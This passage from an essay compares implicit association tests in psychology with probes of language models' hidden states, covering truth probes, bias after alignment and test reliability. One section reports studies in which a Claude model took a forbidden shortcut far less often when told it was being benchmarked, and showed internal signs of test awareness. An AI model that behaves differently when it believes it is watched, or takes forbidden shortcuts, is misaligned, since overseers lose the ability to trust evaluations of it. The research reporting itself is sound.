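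The weak step is the assumption that the changes from training stay close to the output. Training can adjust the weights in every layer, so it will change the hidden states whenever that helps produce a better-rated answer. Developers don't reward hidden states for accuracy either, so the lack of supervision removes one reason to distrust them but doesn't show that they are accurate. Even that advantage would disappear if developers included hidden states in training, for example by rewarding a model for a good probe score, because the hidden states would then come under the same pressure as the answers.

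### Evidence from factual questions

Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, without telling the probe which were which. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and saved the hidden state for each. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect which word was there. They then fitted a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, choosing the weights that make this quantity small:

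loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, this probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their tendency to favor one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Accuracy held up for most models, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have been repeating falsehoods while its hidden states still represented the truth, or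 the unusual prompt may have confused it, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The study did not test models that lie, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the method may find some prominent feature other than knowledge.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes used the hidden state at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on one Mistral model had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output. The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. For some kinds of question on which the model had no clear preference for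 the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. When the model was right most of the time without the probe, the probe added little.

When these probes were trained on one task and tested on another, they rarely did better than the model's output scores, unless the tasks needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent several kinds of truth rather than one. A moral probe trained on one-sentence misdeeds could likewise fail on a long request for advice.

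In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave a testable definition of "hidden knowledge". For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often a score ranks the correct answer higher. They do this with a probe and with several scores based only on the model's output. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks more pairs correctly than the best output score. The definition therefore requires incremental validity, since the probe must improve on what the output already shows.

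One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling a proposed answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Over about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and record labels, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best output score, as it would be if the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the output score 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, whose judgments of proposed answers already contained much of what the probe found. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

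Gekhman and colleagues' study is good evidence that hidden states can contain information missing from a model's answers. In one example, Gemma fails to say who makes the Volvo B58, though nobody trained it to conceal this. The researchers compare the result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which is a failure of retrieval rather than deliberate withholding. The study therefore supports the access argument but provides little evidence about editing.

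### Evidence that models edit

*What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of questions that models decline to answer, bears more directly on editing. The researchers asked 13 models which of two words was more positive. They trained probes on harmless pairs, such as happy and sad or two numbers. For the seven models that answered reliably, they used the model's own answers as labels. Each probe turns the difference between the two words' hidden states into a probability that the model prefers the first word. The researchers then applied the probes to pairs of countries, ideologies, religions, and male and female workers.

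Mistral declined to compare countries, but the probe favored the European country over the African one in 65.6% of pairs. It also favored left-wing ideologies over right-wing ones in 59.6%. For GPT-J, an older model, it favored the left-wing side in 71.3% of pairs, but in only 44.7% for a version trained further on a far-right message board. So the score depends on a model's training data. The most relevant comparison is between two versions of WizardVicuna, one with safety training and one without. Their scores differed from an even split by an average of 7.8 points in the ordinary version and 8.6 in the uncensored one. We would expect this if safety training changed the answers but left these hidden states mostly unchanged. But a word's position on a scale from negative to positive could reflect how Africa is described in English texts, and calling that the model's preference requires further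 argument.

Newer models also change what they do when told they are being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work is tentative, done in a couple of days in a single environment, but the result resembles the experiment in which students gave less prejudiced answers to a Black experimenter.

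Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the model did not voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examined internal readouts from test conversations and a judge scored them. In 43% of the conversations, the judge linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

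Here the direct and indirect measures both rose, so they do not conflict. cheema complains that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on the model's behavior. Using a probe may not avoid the effect, because the model computes its hidden states from text that includes the line about a benchmark, so the line can change them as well as the answer. Similarly, people's IAT scores change with the race of the experimenter.

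### The premises side by side

The case for implicit measures and the case for hidden states rest on four similar premises.

| Premise | People | Language models | Weak point for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | People adjust their answers to look fair | Training favors answers that raters accept | The same training can change hidden states |
| Lack of self-access | People can't find some attitudes by introspection | A model may fail to state information that a probe can decode | A different question may get the information out |
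| Automatic response | A fast task leaves little opportunity to adjust a first reaction | Middle layers do their work before the answer appears | Training shapes early layers too |
| Leakage into behavior | An unreported attitude affects how people treat others | Information missing from answers affects what the model does in a task | A probe can decode information that the model never uses |

Models resemble people most in their access to their own internal states. In every comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, asking the model whether each proposed answer was true ranked the answers better than using its probability of producing them. People also reported more of their first reactions after Hahn and Gawronski asked them to predict their IAT scores. In both cases, part of the gap came from how the question was asked.

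The premise about automatic responses fits models less well. Time pressure can make people fall back on a first evaluation, as the MODE model predicts, but researchers can't put a language model under time pressure because it runs through all its layers for every token. They can look at an earlier layer, and Burns and colleagues found some reason to do so. UnifiedQA has one set of layers that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. When the prompt contained wrong answers, their probe stayed accurate on the first set but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the second, so the disturbance in that model evidently arose in the later layers. But an early layer is early only in the order of computation. It has been through the same training as the rest, whereas a person's first reaction is supposed to come before any attempt to be fair.

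### Association tests for language models

In this argument, a probe has the same role as Anna's D score, but the D score comes from key presses, which are behavior. The closest counterpart to the D score is a model's performance on a task, which researchers can measure without seeing the model's hidden states.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave eight models a word association test. A prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each one. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's that do, minus 1. If six of Julia's eight words are about home and six of Ben's eight are about work, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 indicates no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

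GPT-4 showed almost no bias on standard tests. When a question about social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, the model's answer correctly indicated this 98% of the time. But on the association test, it paired all eight pleasant words in one list with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

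They also tested decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Models made biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in their associations. GPT-4's bias was also weaker when it had to say yes or no about a single person instead of choosing between two.

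To relate the two tests, Bai and colleagues put them in one prompt, so that GPT-4 made its decision just after sorting the words. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. This is weaker support for the association test than it seems, because the decisions used the same kinds of words and the model could see the associations it had just written. More surprisingly, the association test predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) did. Those embeddings came from separate OpenAI models, but a check on an open Llama model gave the same result. This counts against assuming that representations further inside a model are a better guide to what it does.

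*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines why a model can do so well on direct questions and so badly on associations. It compares Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. With explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". With implicit prompts, it had to pair the words itself.

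| Prompts | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% biased | 8.1% biased | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% biased | 91.4% biased | 50% |

The implicit score rose by 27 points after alignment, though it should have stayed about the same if alignment only edited answers. Sun and colleagues looked for the reason in the hidden states of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the hidden states for "black" and "white" from an association prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or color. In the aligned model, this raised the probability of "color" by 0.188 more than that of "race". In the unaligned model, the difference was close to zero. The aligned model seems to have represented the words as colors, which would not have triggered its training to avoid racial bias.

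This result counts against the simple form of the argument from training, because training meant to improve answers changed the hidden states. It also makes the association score harder to interpret. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. Sun and colleagues still count an association between "black" and "guilty" as biased if a reader could take it to be about race. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm, but if the model processes "black" as a color, the association doesn't show a hidden attitude toward Black people. GPT-4's perfect score may have a similar explanation, since Bai and colleagues also found smaller effects with African and Arab names than with the word "black".

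Unlike Anna's IAT, neither of these tests has correct answers. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) describes a version of the IAT for language models that keeps a correct answer for every item. The model sees one word and two pairs of categories, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and has to choose the pair the word belongs to. For "salary", the correct pair is the one that contains "Career". In other trials the pairs are "Male + Family" and "Female + Career". The score is how much more often the model is right when the pairs fit the stereotype than when they don't. Refusals and badly formatted replies are analyzed separately, so they don't count as errors.

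| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower when the career pairs went against the stereotype, or about seven more errors in 80 trials. Both GPT-5 results and Gemini's result for science were compatible with no difference. Cohen and Kincaid warn that such a result does not prove a model is neutral. A person who makes no errors on an IAT can still have a high D score because of hesitation, which this test can't measure. With so few errors to count, the test may also miss associations that show up when a model can pair words freely.

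### What "implicit" means for a model

Bai and colleagues caution against comparing their scores directly with IAT scores, and a newer study that gave the models' test to people supports this caution. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines attitudes to a Dutch street language that people associate with migrant communities. Eighty-three people took an IAT and also rated the language directly. Seven models gave the same ratings and took the word association test. A separate group of 40 people then took that association test, writing a name after each word.

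In 100 of 160 completed tests, people gave every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migrant background and every standard Dutch word to the other name. They had apparently noticed what the words had in common and applied a rule. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that, in people, the test is an indirect form of self-report rather than a measure of automatic associations. They argue that "implicit", in research on models, describes how the question is asked and should not be taken to imply a separate mental process.

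Scores on the indirect and direct tests correlated at 0.19 in people and 0.58 in models. This may be because people have automatic and deliberate processes that can disagree, while a model uses the same weights for both tests. However, the 0.19 comes from comparing people with one another, and the 0.58 from comparing seven models under several instructions. A model that had seen little Straattaal in training would score low on both tests, which alone would produce a correlation. The figures are therefore better evidence that the two tests measure some of the same things in models than that models lack anything like two processes.

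### Where a probe differs from the IAT

Several well-known complaints about the IAT, such as those about task switching and deliberate slowing, concern the step between an association and a key press. Probes skip this step, so the complaints apply less to them. But Anna's associations did affect her behavior, if only trivially, by slowing her down, while a probe may decode something that has no effect on what the model writes. Checking an indirect score against an outside criterion is therefore even more important for probes than for the IAT.

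Researchers can also repeat a probe's measurement almost exactly. The same prompt and weights give the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences, while Anna will be more tired or more practiced the second time she takes the test. This removes the kind of noise that makes one person's D score hard to trust, but the result still depends on how researchers worded the prompt and which examples they used to train the probe.

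Critics of the IAT have long asked whether D measures a person's own attitude or what that person has picked up from society. The question is harder to answer for a moral probe because the probe needs training examples. The formula for D doesn't depend on anyone's moral labels, whereas a moral probe's accuracy usually measures agreement with the people who labeled its examples. Gekhman and colleagues could show that their probe was right about the Volvo because there is a fact about who makes it. If a moral probe gives "wrong" and the model answers "it depends", no such fact can settle which is better, and the gap may only mean that the model's answer differs from the labelers' judgments.

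Two methods reduce this dependence. Tang and colleagues used the models' own answers to harmless questions as labels, and Burns and colleagues used no labels at all. But the second method assumes that each question has a clear answer, and Burns and colleagues left less clear-cut questions for future work. It also can't distinguish a model's own view from a prediction of what most people would say, since in both cases a statement and its negation get opposite answers.

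Researchers who study models have two further advantages over psychologists. They can compare a model with an earlier copy that had not yet learned to give acceptable answers, as Sun and colleagues did. Psychologists can't test a version of Anna who didn't grow up among people who disapprove of prejudice. Model researchers can also change a hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Much of the argument over the IAT concerns correlations, which don't show whether an association causes anything. When Sun and colleagues replaced the hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones that clearly referred to race, the model made fewer biased pairings.

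## Do the scores come out the same when the measurement is repeated?

It makes sense to trust Anna's D score over her questionnaire only if she would get a similar score on another day. If she scores 0.5 today and 0.1 next month, there may be no lasting disagreement between the two measures to explain.

Greenwald and Lai pooled reliability figures from 166 articles. Their averages cover agreement within one sitting (internal consistency) and between two (the retest correlation).

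| Measure | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brief IAT | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Evaluative priming | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The IAT averages come from 257 estimates of internal consistency and 58 retest correlations. Evaluative priming, the "bona fide pipeline" of Fazio and colleagues, has much lower internal consistency and retest reliability.

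With a retest correlation of 0.50, a person's score can change a lot between tests. Suppose D scores average 0.35 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Anna's first score of 0.5 is 0.15 above the average, so the best guess for her second score is half as far above it, at about 0.43. Roughly two-thirds of people with her first score would get between 0.08 and 0.77 the second time, a range from almost no preference to a strong one.

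Self-reports usually give more stable scores than implicit measures. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, gave people both kinds of measure twice, one to two months apart, in two studies of racial attitudes, political attitudes and self-concept. The average retest correlation was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for self-reports, although the two kinds had similar internal consistency. The samples were not large; the race IAT data from this research that Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) reanalyzed came from 116 people tested a month apart.

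Self-reports had a smaller advantage in a study of more than 3,000 medical students, which *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) cites against the IAT. In their first and fourth years of medical school and their second year of residency, the students took a race IAT and rated how warmly they felt toward each group. Correlations between years ranged from 0.37 to 0.40 for the IAT and from 0.43 to 0.52 for the ratings. Over the full six years, the correlation was 0.40 for the IAT and 0.43 for the ratings, so the ratings were hardly more stable than the IAT.

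Greenwald and Lai consider the IAT's reliability good enough for studies that correlate scores across many people, but not for describing one person. Averaging several sittings would help. If a score consists of a stable part and random noise, then

reliability of the average = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance ÷ number of sittings)

With a retest correlation of 0.50, scores vary as much between one person's sittings as they do between people's stable levels. Averaging four sittings would therefore give a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.80, but very few people who check their implicit bias online take the test four times on different days.

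### What noise does to correlations

Noise in a test also weakens its correlation with everything else. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation between an implicit attitude and some behavior is 0.40, and the measures of both have a reliability of 0.50, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.20, which is 0.40 multiplied by the square root of 0.50 × 0.50. Dividing the observed correlation by that square root gives an estimate of the true one.

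This matters for a comparison that should favor implicit measures. If the IAT and evaluative priming both reach an attitude that people leave out of their self-reports, they should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-reports. Schimmack reports these correlations:

| Topic | IAT and priming | IAT and self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Political orientation | 0.38 | 0.63 |
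| Self-esteem | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The IAT agrees better with self-ratings than with priming on all three topics, but priming is a noisy measure, and noise lowers its correlation with the IAT. Correcting for the internal consistencies from Greenwald and Lai (0.80 for the IAT and 0.53 for priming) raises that correlation for race from 0.24 to 0.24 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.53), or 0.37. If self-ratings have an internal consistency of 0.80, the same correction raises the IAT's race correlation with them from 0.31 to 0.39, about the same as for priming.

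The corrected figures depend on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. With retest correlations of 0.50 for the IAT, 0.26 for priming and 0.75 for self-ratings, the corrected figures for race are 0.67 and 0.51, and the two implicit measures now agree better with each other. Internal consistency is the right choice if people took both tests in one sitting, and retest correlations are better if they took them on different days.

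Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit attitude measures*, made this correction with more data. They tested people four times, two weeks apart, with two versions of the IAT and a version of evaluative priming. After they modeled the noise, the three measures of racial attitudes correlated substantially and seemed to reflect one underlying factor. But no plausible correction would turn the 0.02 correlation for self-esteem into a substantial one.

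Attenuation can therefore explain a weak correlation in a study, but correcting for it doesn't make anyone's score more accurate. A company that used the IAT to pick managers would have to rely on the noisy scores and their observed correlation of 0.20, whatever the true correlation was. The formula also assumes that errors on the two measures are random and unrelated. If two timed tests correlate partly because of their shared method, the correction inflates that part of the correlation too.

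### Noise or context?

Some psychologists don't consider low stability a defect. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that attitudes change with the situation, so a good measure of them should change too. A critic had likened the IAT to measuring height with a stack of melting ice cubes. Jost, like Greenwald and colleagues, instead compares it to measuring blood pressure, which rises with exertion and caffeine. Jost adds that many IATs are at least as repeatable as the blood pressure readings people take themselves.

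The best evidence for this view is a 2008 experiment by Gschwendner, Hofmann and Schmitt, which Gawronski (2019) describes. People took an IAT twice, two weeks apart. Their scores correlated at only 0.29 on the standard version, compared with 0.72 on a version with background pictures that gave the faces a meaningful setting. If the scores had varied only because of random noise in people's key presses, the pictures probably would not have raised the correlation so much.

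Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?* that a test with high internal consistency can't consist mostly of random noise. If its retest correlation is much lower, something systematic must differ between sittings. They think this is partly a person's momentary state, but it could also be a feature of the test. Suppose Anna starts with White faces and good words sharing a key at the first sitting, and with Black faces and good words sharing a key at the second. The order could shift her whole score, and the two halves of each sitting would still agree.

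Schimmack argues that situations matter little. If racial attitudes changed between occasions, an IAT and a self-report taken on the same occasion should correlate more strongly than ones taken in different years. Among the medical students, the correlations were 0.19 to 0.20 on the same occasion and 0.17 to 0.19 across occasions. This is evidence against temporary changes that affect both measures, but a temporary state that affected only the IAT would not show up in this comparison.

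Elder and colleagues tried to separate the processes that contribute to an IAT result, using statistical models that estimate from people's errors how strong their associations are and how well they work out the correct key. The six datasets covered 2,036 people, who repeated the test after intervals ranging from a few minutes to two years. In one of the models, the ability to work out the correct key was fairly stable, with a consistency of 0.52, compared with 0.32 for the association of White with good and 0.10 for that of Black with bad.

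Elder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the associations themselves changed or the models estimated them poorly. Noise seems to have played a large part. Most people took both tests in a single browser session, when their surroundings can hardly have changed, yet the associations were not clearly more consistent when the tests were closer together. The models also don't use response times, so these figures don't apply directly to the D score.

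In 2025 Moreau defended implicit measures in *Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs*, a comment on Corneille and Gawronski's case for self-reports. Corneille and Gawronski agreed that a measure of a passing state need not be stable. But they were discussing research that uses scores to predict something later, and a score that has changed by then is of little use. Moreau also suggested that self-reports may be too coarse to catch small changes between situations. Corneille and Gawronski replied that psychologists have validated many questionnaires for measuring states, and said they knew of no evidence that implicit measures work better for this.

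Moreau also proposed combining implicit and explicit measures and looking for differences between stable traits and momentary fluctuations. Corneille and Gawronski would rather compare two self-reports, one about how a person feels now and one about how she generally feels. They consider a gap between an IAT and a questionnaire difficult, perhaps impossible, to interpret because the two differ in so many ways.

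The appeal to context is a problem for anyone who thinks Anna's D score is truer than her questionnaire. People who speak of her true attitude usually mean something she will still have next month. The more her score depends on the situation, the less they can learn from it about that lasting attitude, though it may still be a good record of what came to mind that afternoon. Schimmack asks how the IAT website could ethically give visitors feedback about themselves if their scores were merely a product of the moment.

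### Stable places, unstable people

In 2017, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg took the argument from context furthest by proposing that most of the systematic variation in implicit bias comes from situations, including where and when people live. They called this the "bias of crowds". According to Greenwald and Lai, the main evidence for this was that the average race IAT score of White people in each US state was very stable over ten years. The proposal also explains why six-year-olds have about the same average bias as adults even though individual scores fluctuate from week to week, a puzzle Gawronski describes. If children and adults live in the same culture, and that culture determines which associations come to mind, their averages should be similar.

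Connor and Evers objected in 2020 that averaging removes noise, so state averages would be stable even if bias were entirely a trait of individuals that the IAT measures badly. Suppose D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, and the true state averages have a standard deviation of 0.04. Researchers test 1,000 people in each state, and ten years later test 1,000 others. The variance between states is 0.04², or 0.0016, and chance adds 0.4² ÷ 1,000, or 0.00016, to the variance of each year's averages. The averages from the two years will then correlate at 0.0016 ÷ 0.00176, or 0.91. This correlation is the same whether individual scores have a retest correlation of 0.9 or 0.1.

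The stability of state averages therefore can't show whether bias belongs to people or to places. A better test would follow people who move between states. If bias belongs to places, the movers' scores should drift toward the average of their new state.

The same arithmetic explains how a test can be useful for research on regions such as Ohio but not for interpreting the disagreement between one person's questionnaire and D score, such as Anna's.

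### Repeating a probe

When repeating a probe measurement, it is more useful to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the training examples, the layer, the prompt wording, the dataset or the method of fitting the probe, than to run the same probe twice on the same text. An identical run shows only that the computer can repeat a calculation, just as rescoring Anna's recorded key presses would give 0.5 again.

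Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight lists:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) ÷ (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and (1, −2, 1), the products add up to 4.5 and the lengths are about 2.29 and 2.45, so the cosine is 0.80. With thousands of numbers, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce.

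*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tests how much its six moral probes depend on the choice of training examples. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training texts, in 32 pairs, so many different directions could separate the texts. The study therefore draws 32 pairs at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and fits a new probe. It does this 200 times and calls a direction stable if the new probes' average cosine similarity with the original is above 0.8.

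This is closer to internal consistency than to a retest, because all the new probes come from the same 32 pairs, which one language model wrote from a few hand-written examples. If those texts share a quirk, every new probe can pick it up.

### Changing the prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared both kinds of repeat, using probes meant to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. To build one, researchers average the hidden states for prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference is the probe's list of weights. The method doesn't specify how the prompts should announce a test, so Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them in 36 pairs and put the same tasks in all of them.

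Noël got nearly the same direction from two different halves of the tasks when the wording stayed the same (cosine 0.9995), but changing the wording reduced the cosine to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. IAT scores are also more consistent within one sitting than across two, but the gap here is much larger. The direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from all the tasks. Adding more tasks would therefore have made the probe look very reliable without bringing it closer to a probe with different wording.

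The wording also changed the conclusions. Researchers use these probes to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and published studies disagree. Noël scored four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on the same 400 prompts with all 36 probes. Larger models tended to score higher on 21 of the probes and lower on the other 15.

To measure how far such scores can be trusted, Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on several choices by the researcher. The coefficient for comparing models is

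M ÷ (M + P/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

where M is the variance between models, P is how much the differences between models depend on the prompt wording, I is how much they depend on the test items, and R is what remains. The researcher uses k wordings and n sets of items. This extends the formula for averaging several IAT sittings, with more than one source of error.

With one wording and one set of items, the reliability coefficient was 0.018, far below a conventional standard of 0.80. Adding items without limit would raise it to only 0.021, but adding wordings could raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80 if models really differ as much as the published scores imply. These figures are rough because they come from four models in one family. In two other families the coefficient varied, but its highest value was 0.263.

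A probe that scores the mother's snooping needs to rank texts well within one model, and a coefficient for ranking models doesn't measure that. The cosine of 0.37 is more relevant but not decisive, because numbers in a hidden state tend to rise and fall together. Two probes with quite different weights can therefore still rank texts in a similar order.

Jost's defense of the IAT would not work here, because Noël scored the same 400 prompts each time. The hidden states were the same and only the probe changed. If a different prompt had changed the model's hidden states, a probe might have been right to give a different score. The equivalent for the IAT would be psychologists replacing the formula for D while Anna's key presses stayed the same.

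Truth probes have a similar problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on statements alone and on the same kinds of statements with an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For factual questions, the two resulting directions were almost at right angles. Probes trained without the instruction carried over to statements with it fairly well for arithmetic but less well for facts. The instruction may change how a model processes a statement, so some of this difference could be in the model, unlike in Noël's experiment.

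### Changing the dataset, layer or method

Probes can also fail on new kinds of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. It compares each probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Words only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
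|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The figures are accuracies, with 0.50 as chance. The first row is impressive because comparisons of numbers have little in common with translations except that both can be true or false. In the second row, the 13B probe gets 93% of the statements wrong. It has probably learned to detect whether the first number is bigger. When it is, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false. Training on both kinds of comparison removes this shortcut, since the order of the numbers no longer predicts the answer.

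A moral probe could make the same mistake. If every "wrong" example in its training set involves secrecy, it may classify a surprise party as wrong, and testing it on new examples with the same pattern wouldn't reveal the error.

More capable models may have more consistent truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for truth in affirmative statements comes closer to a general truth direction as models improve. It also compared several methods of fitting a probe, two of which produced similar distributions of scores on one set of yes-or-no questions. This is only weak evidence that the methods agree, because two probes can have the same distribution of scores while giving high scores to different questions.

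Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues in 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A probe that represents the difference should not accept both statements in a pair or reject both. Their contradiction index measures how far it does:

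index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

Each p is the probe's probability that the version is true. If the probe gives the safe and harmful statements 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No", the index is 0.129 + 0.069, or about 0.20. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", the index is about 0.77.

One dataset included pairs written as separate statements, and another created every pair by adding "not". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by an average of 0.07 between these datasets. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", the average difference was 0.32. The index changed little with the style of the pairs and much more when the statements in each pair no longer had opposite meanings, as it should.

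This is encouraging, but the analysis included only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate. Even in the larger models, just over half of the layers met that threshold, and 28% reached 75% accuracy. Sadiekh and colleagues also trained each probe ten times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes the differences between runs, which would have shown how repeatable a single probe is.

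The best layer can be hard to identify. Noël reanalyzed a study that had reported which layer of each model showed the strongest signs of test awareness. When the sample of test items changed, the top layer typically varied over a range of about a quarter of the model's layers, and in one case over 83% of them. Several layers did almost equally well, so small changes in the data could change which one came first.

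### What a retest would look like

A retest coefficient for a moral probe would be the correlation between the scores that two independently built probes give the same texts. One team could write 200 examples based on a written definition of "wrong", choose its prompts and layer, and fit a probe. A second team would do the same with the same definition, without seeing the first team's examples. Both probes would then score several hundred new stories, including the one about the mother who reads her son's messages.

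If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50, the probes would be about as repeatable as the IAT, and averaging four such probes would give a reliability of about 0.80. Researchers could also vary one choice at a time to find out which matters most. They also need to test the model's stated verdicts with several wordings of the question, because an unstable answer can produce a gap between probe and verdict as easily as an unstable probe can.

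For a single story, whether the score stays on the same side of zero matters more than the correlation. The mother's score of 1.5 was on the "wrong" side. If the second team's probe gave −0.4, there would be little reason to think that the model's hidden states contained a judgment of her that its answer left out.

Even a very high coefficient between two teams' probes could arise just because both respond to certain words. In the 400 prompts that Noël scored, a classifier that only counted words could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices" and "write".

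## How well do association tests predict what people do?

We would learn little about Anna from even a perfectly repeatable score if it were unrelated to what she does outside the test. If her D score of 0.5 is a more accurate measure of her attitudes than her questionnaire, it should better predict how she treats Black and White people. Psychologists have been testing claims like this since 2000. By 2009 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies.

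### Three meta-analyses

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 reports covering 184 separate samples and 14,900 people. The topics included race, consumer choices, politics and drug use, and the outcomes included judgments and physiological reactions as well as behavior. IAT scores correlated with these outcomes at 0.274 on average. Self-reports, available for 156 of the samples, correlated more strongly, at 0.361, but their correlations varied much more from study to study.

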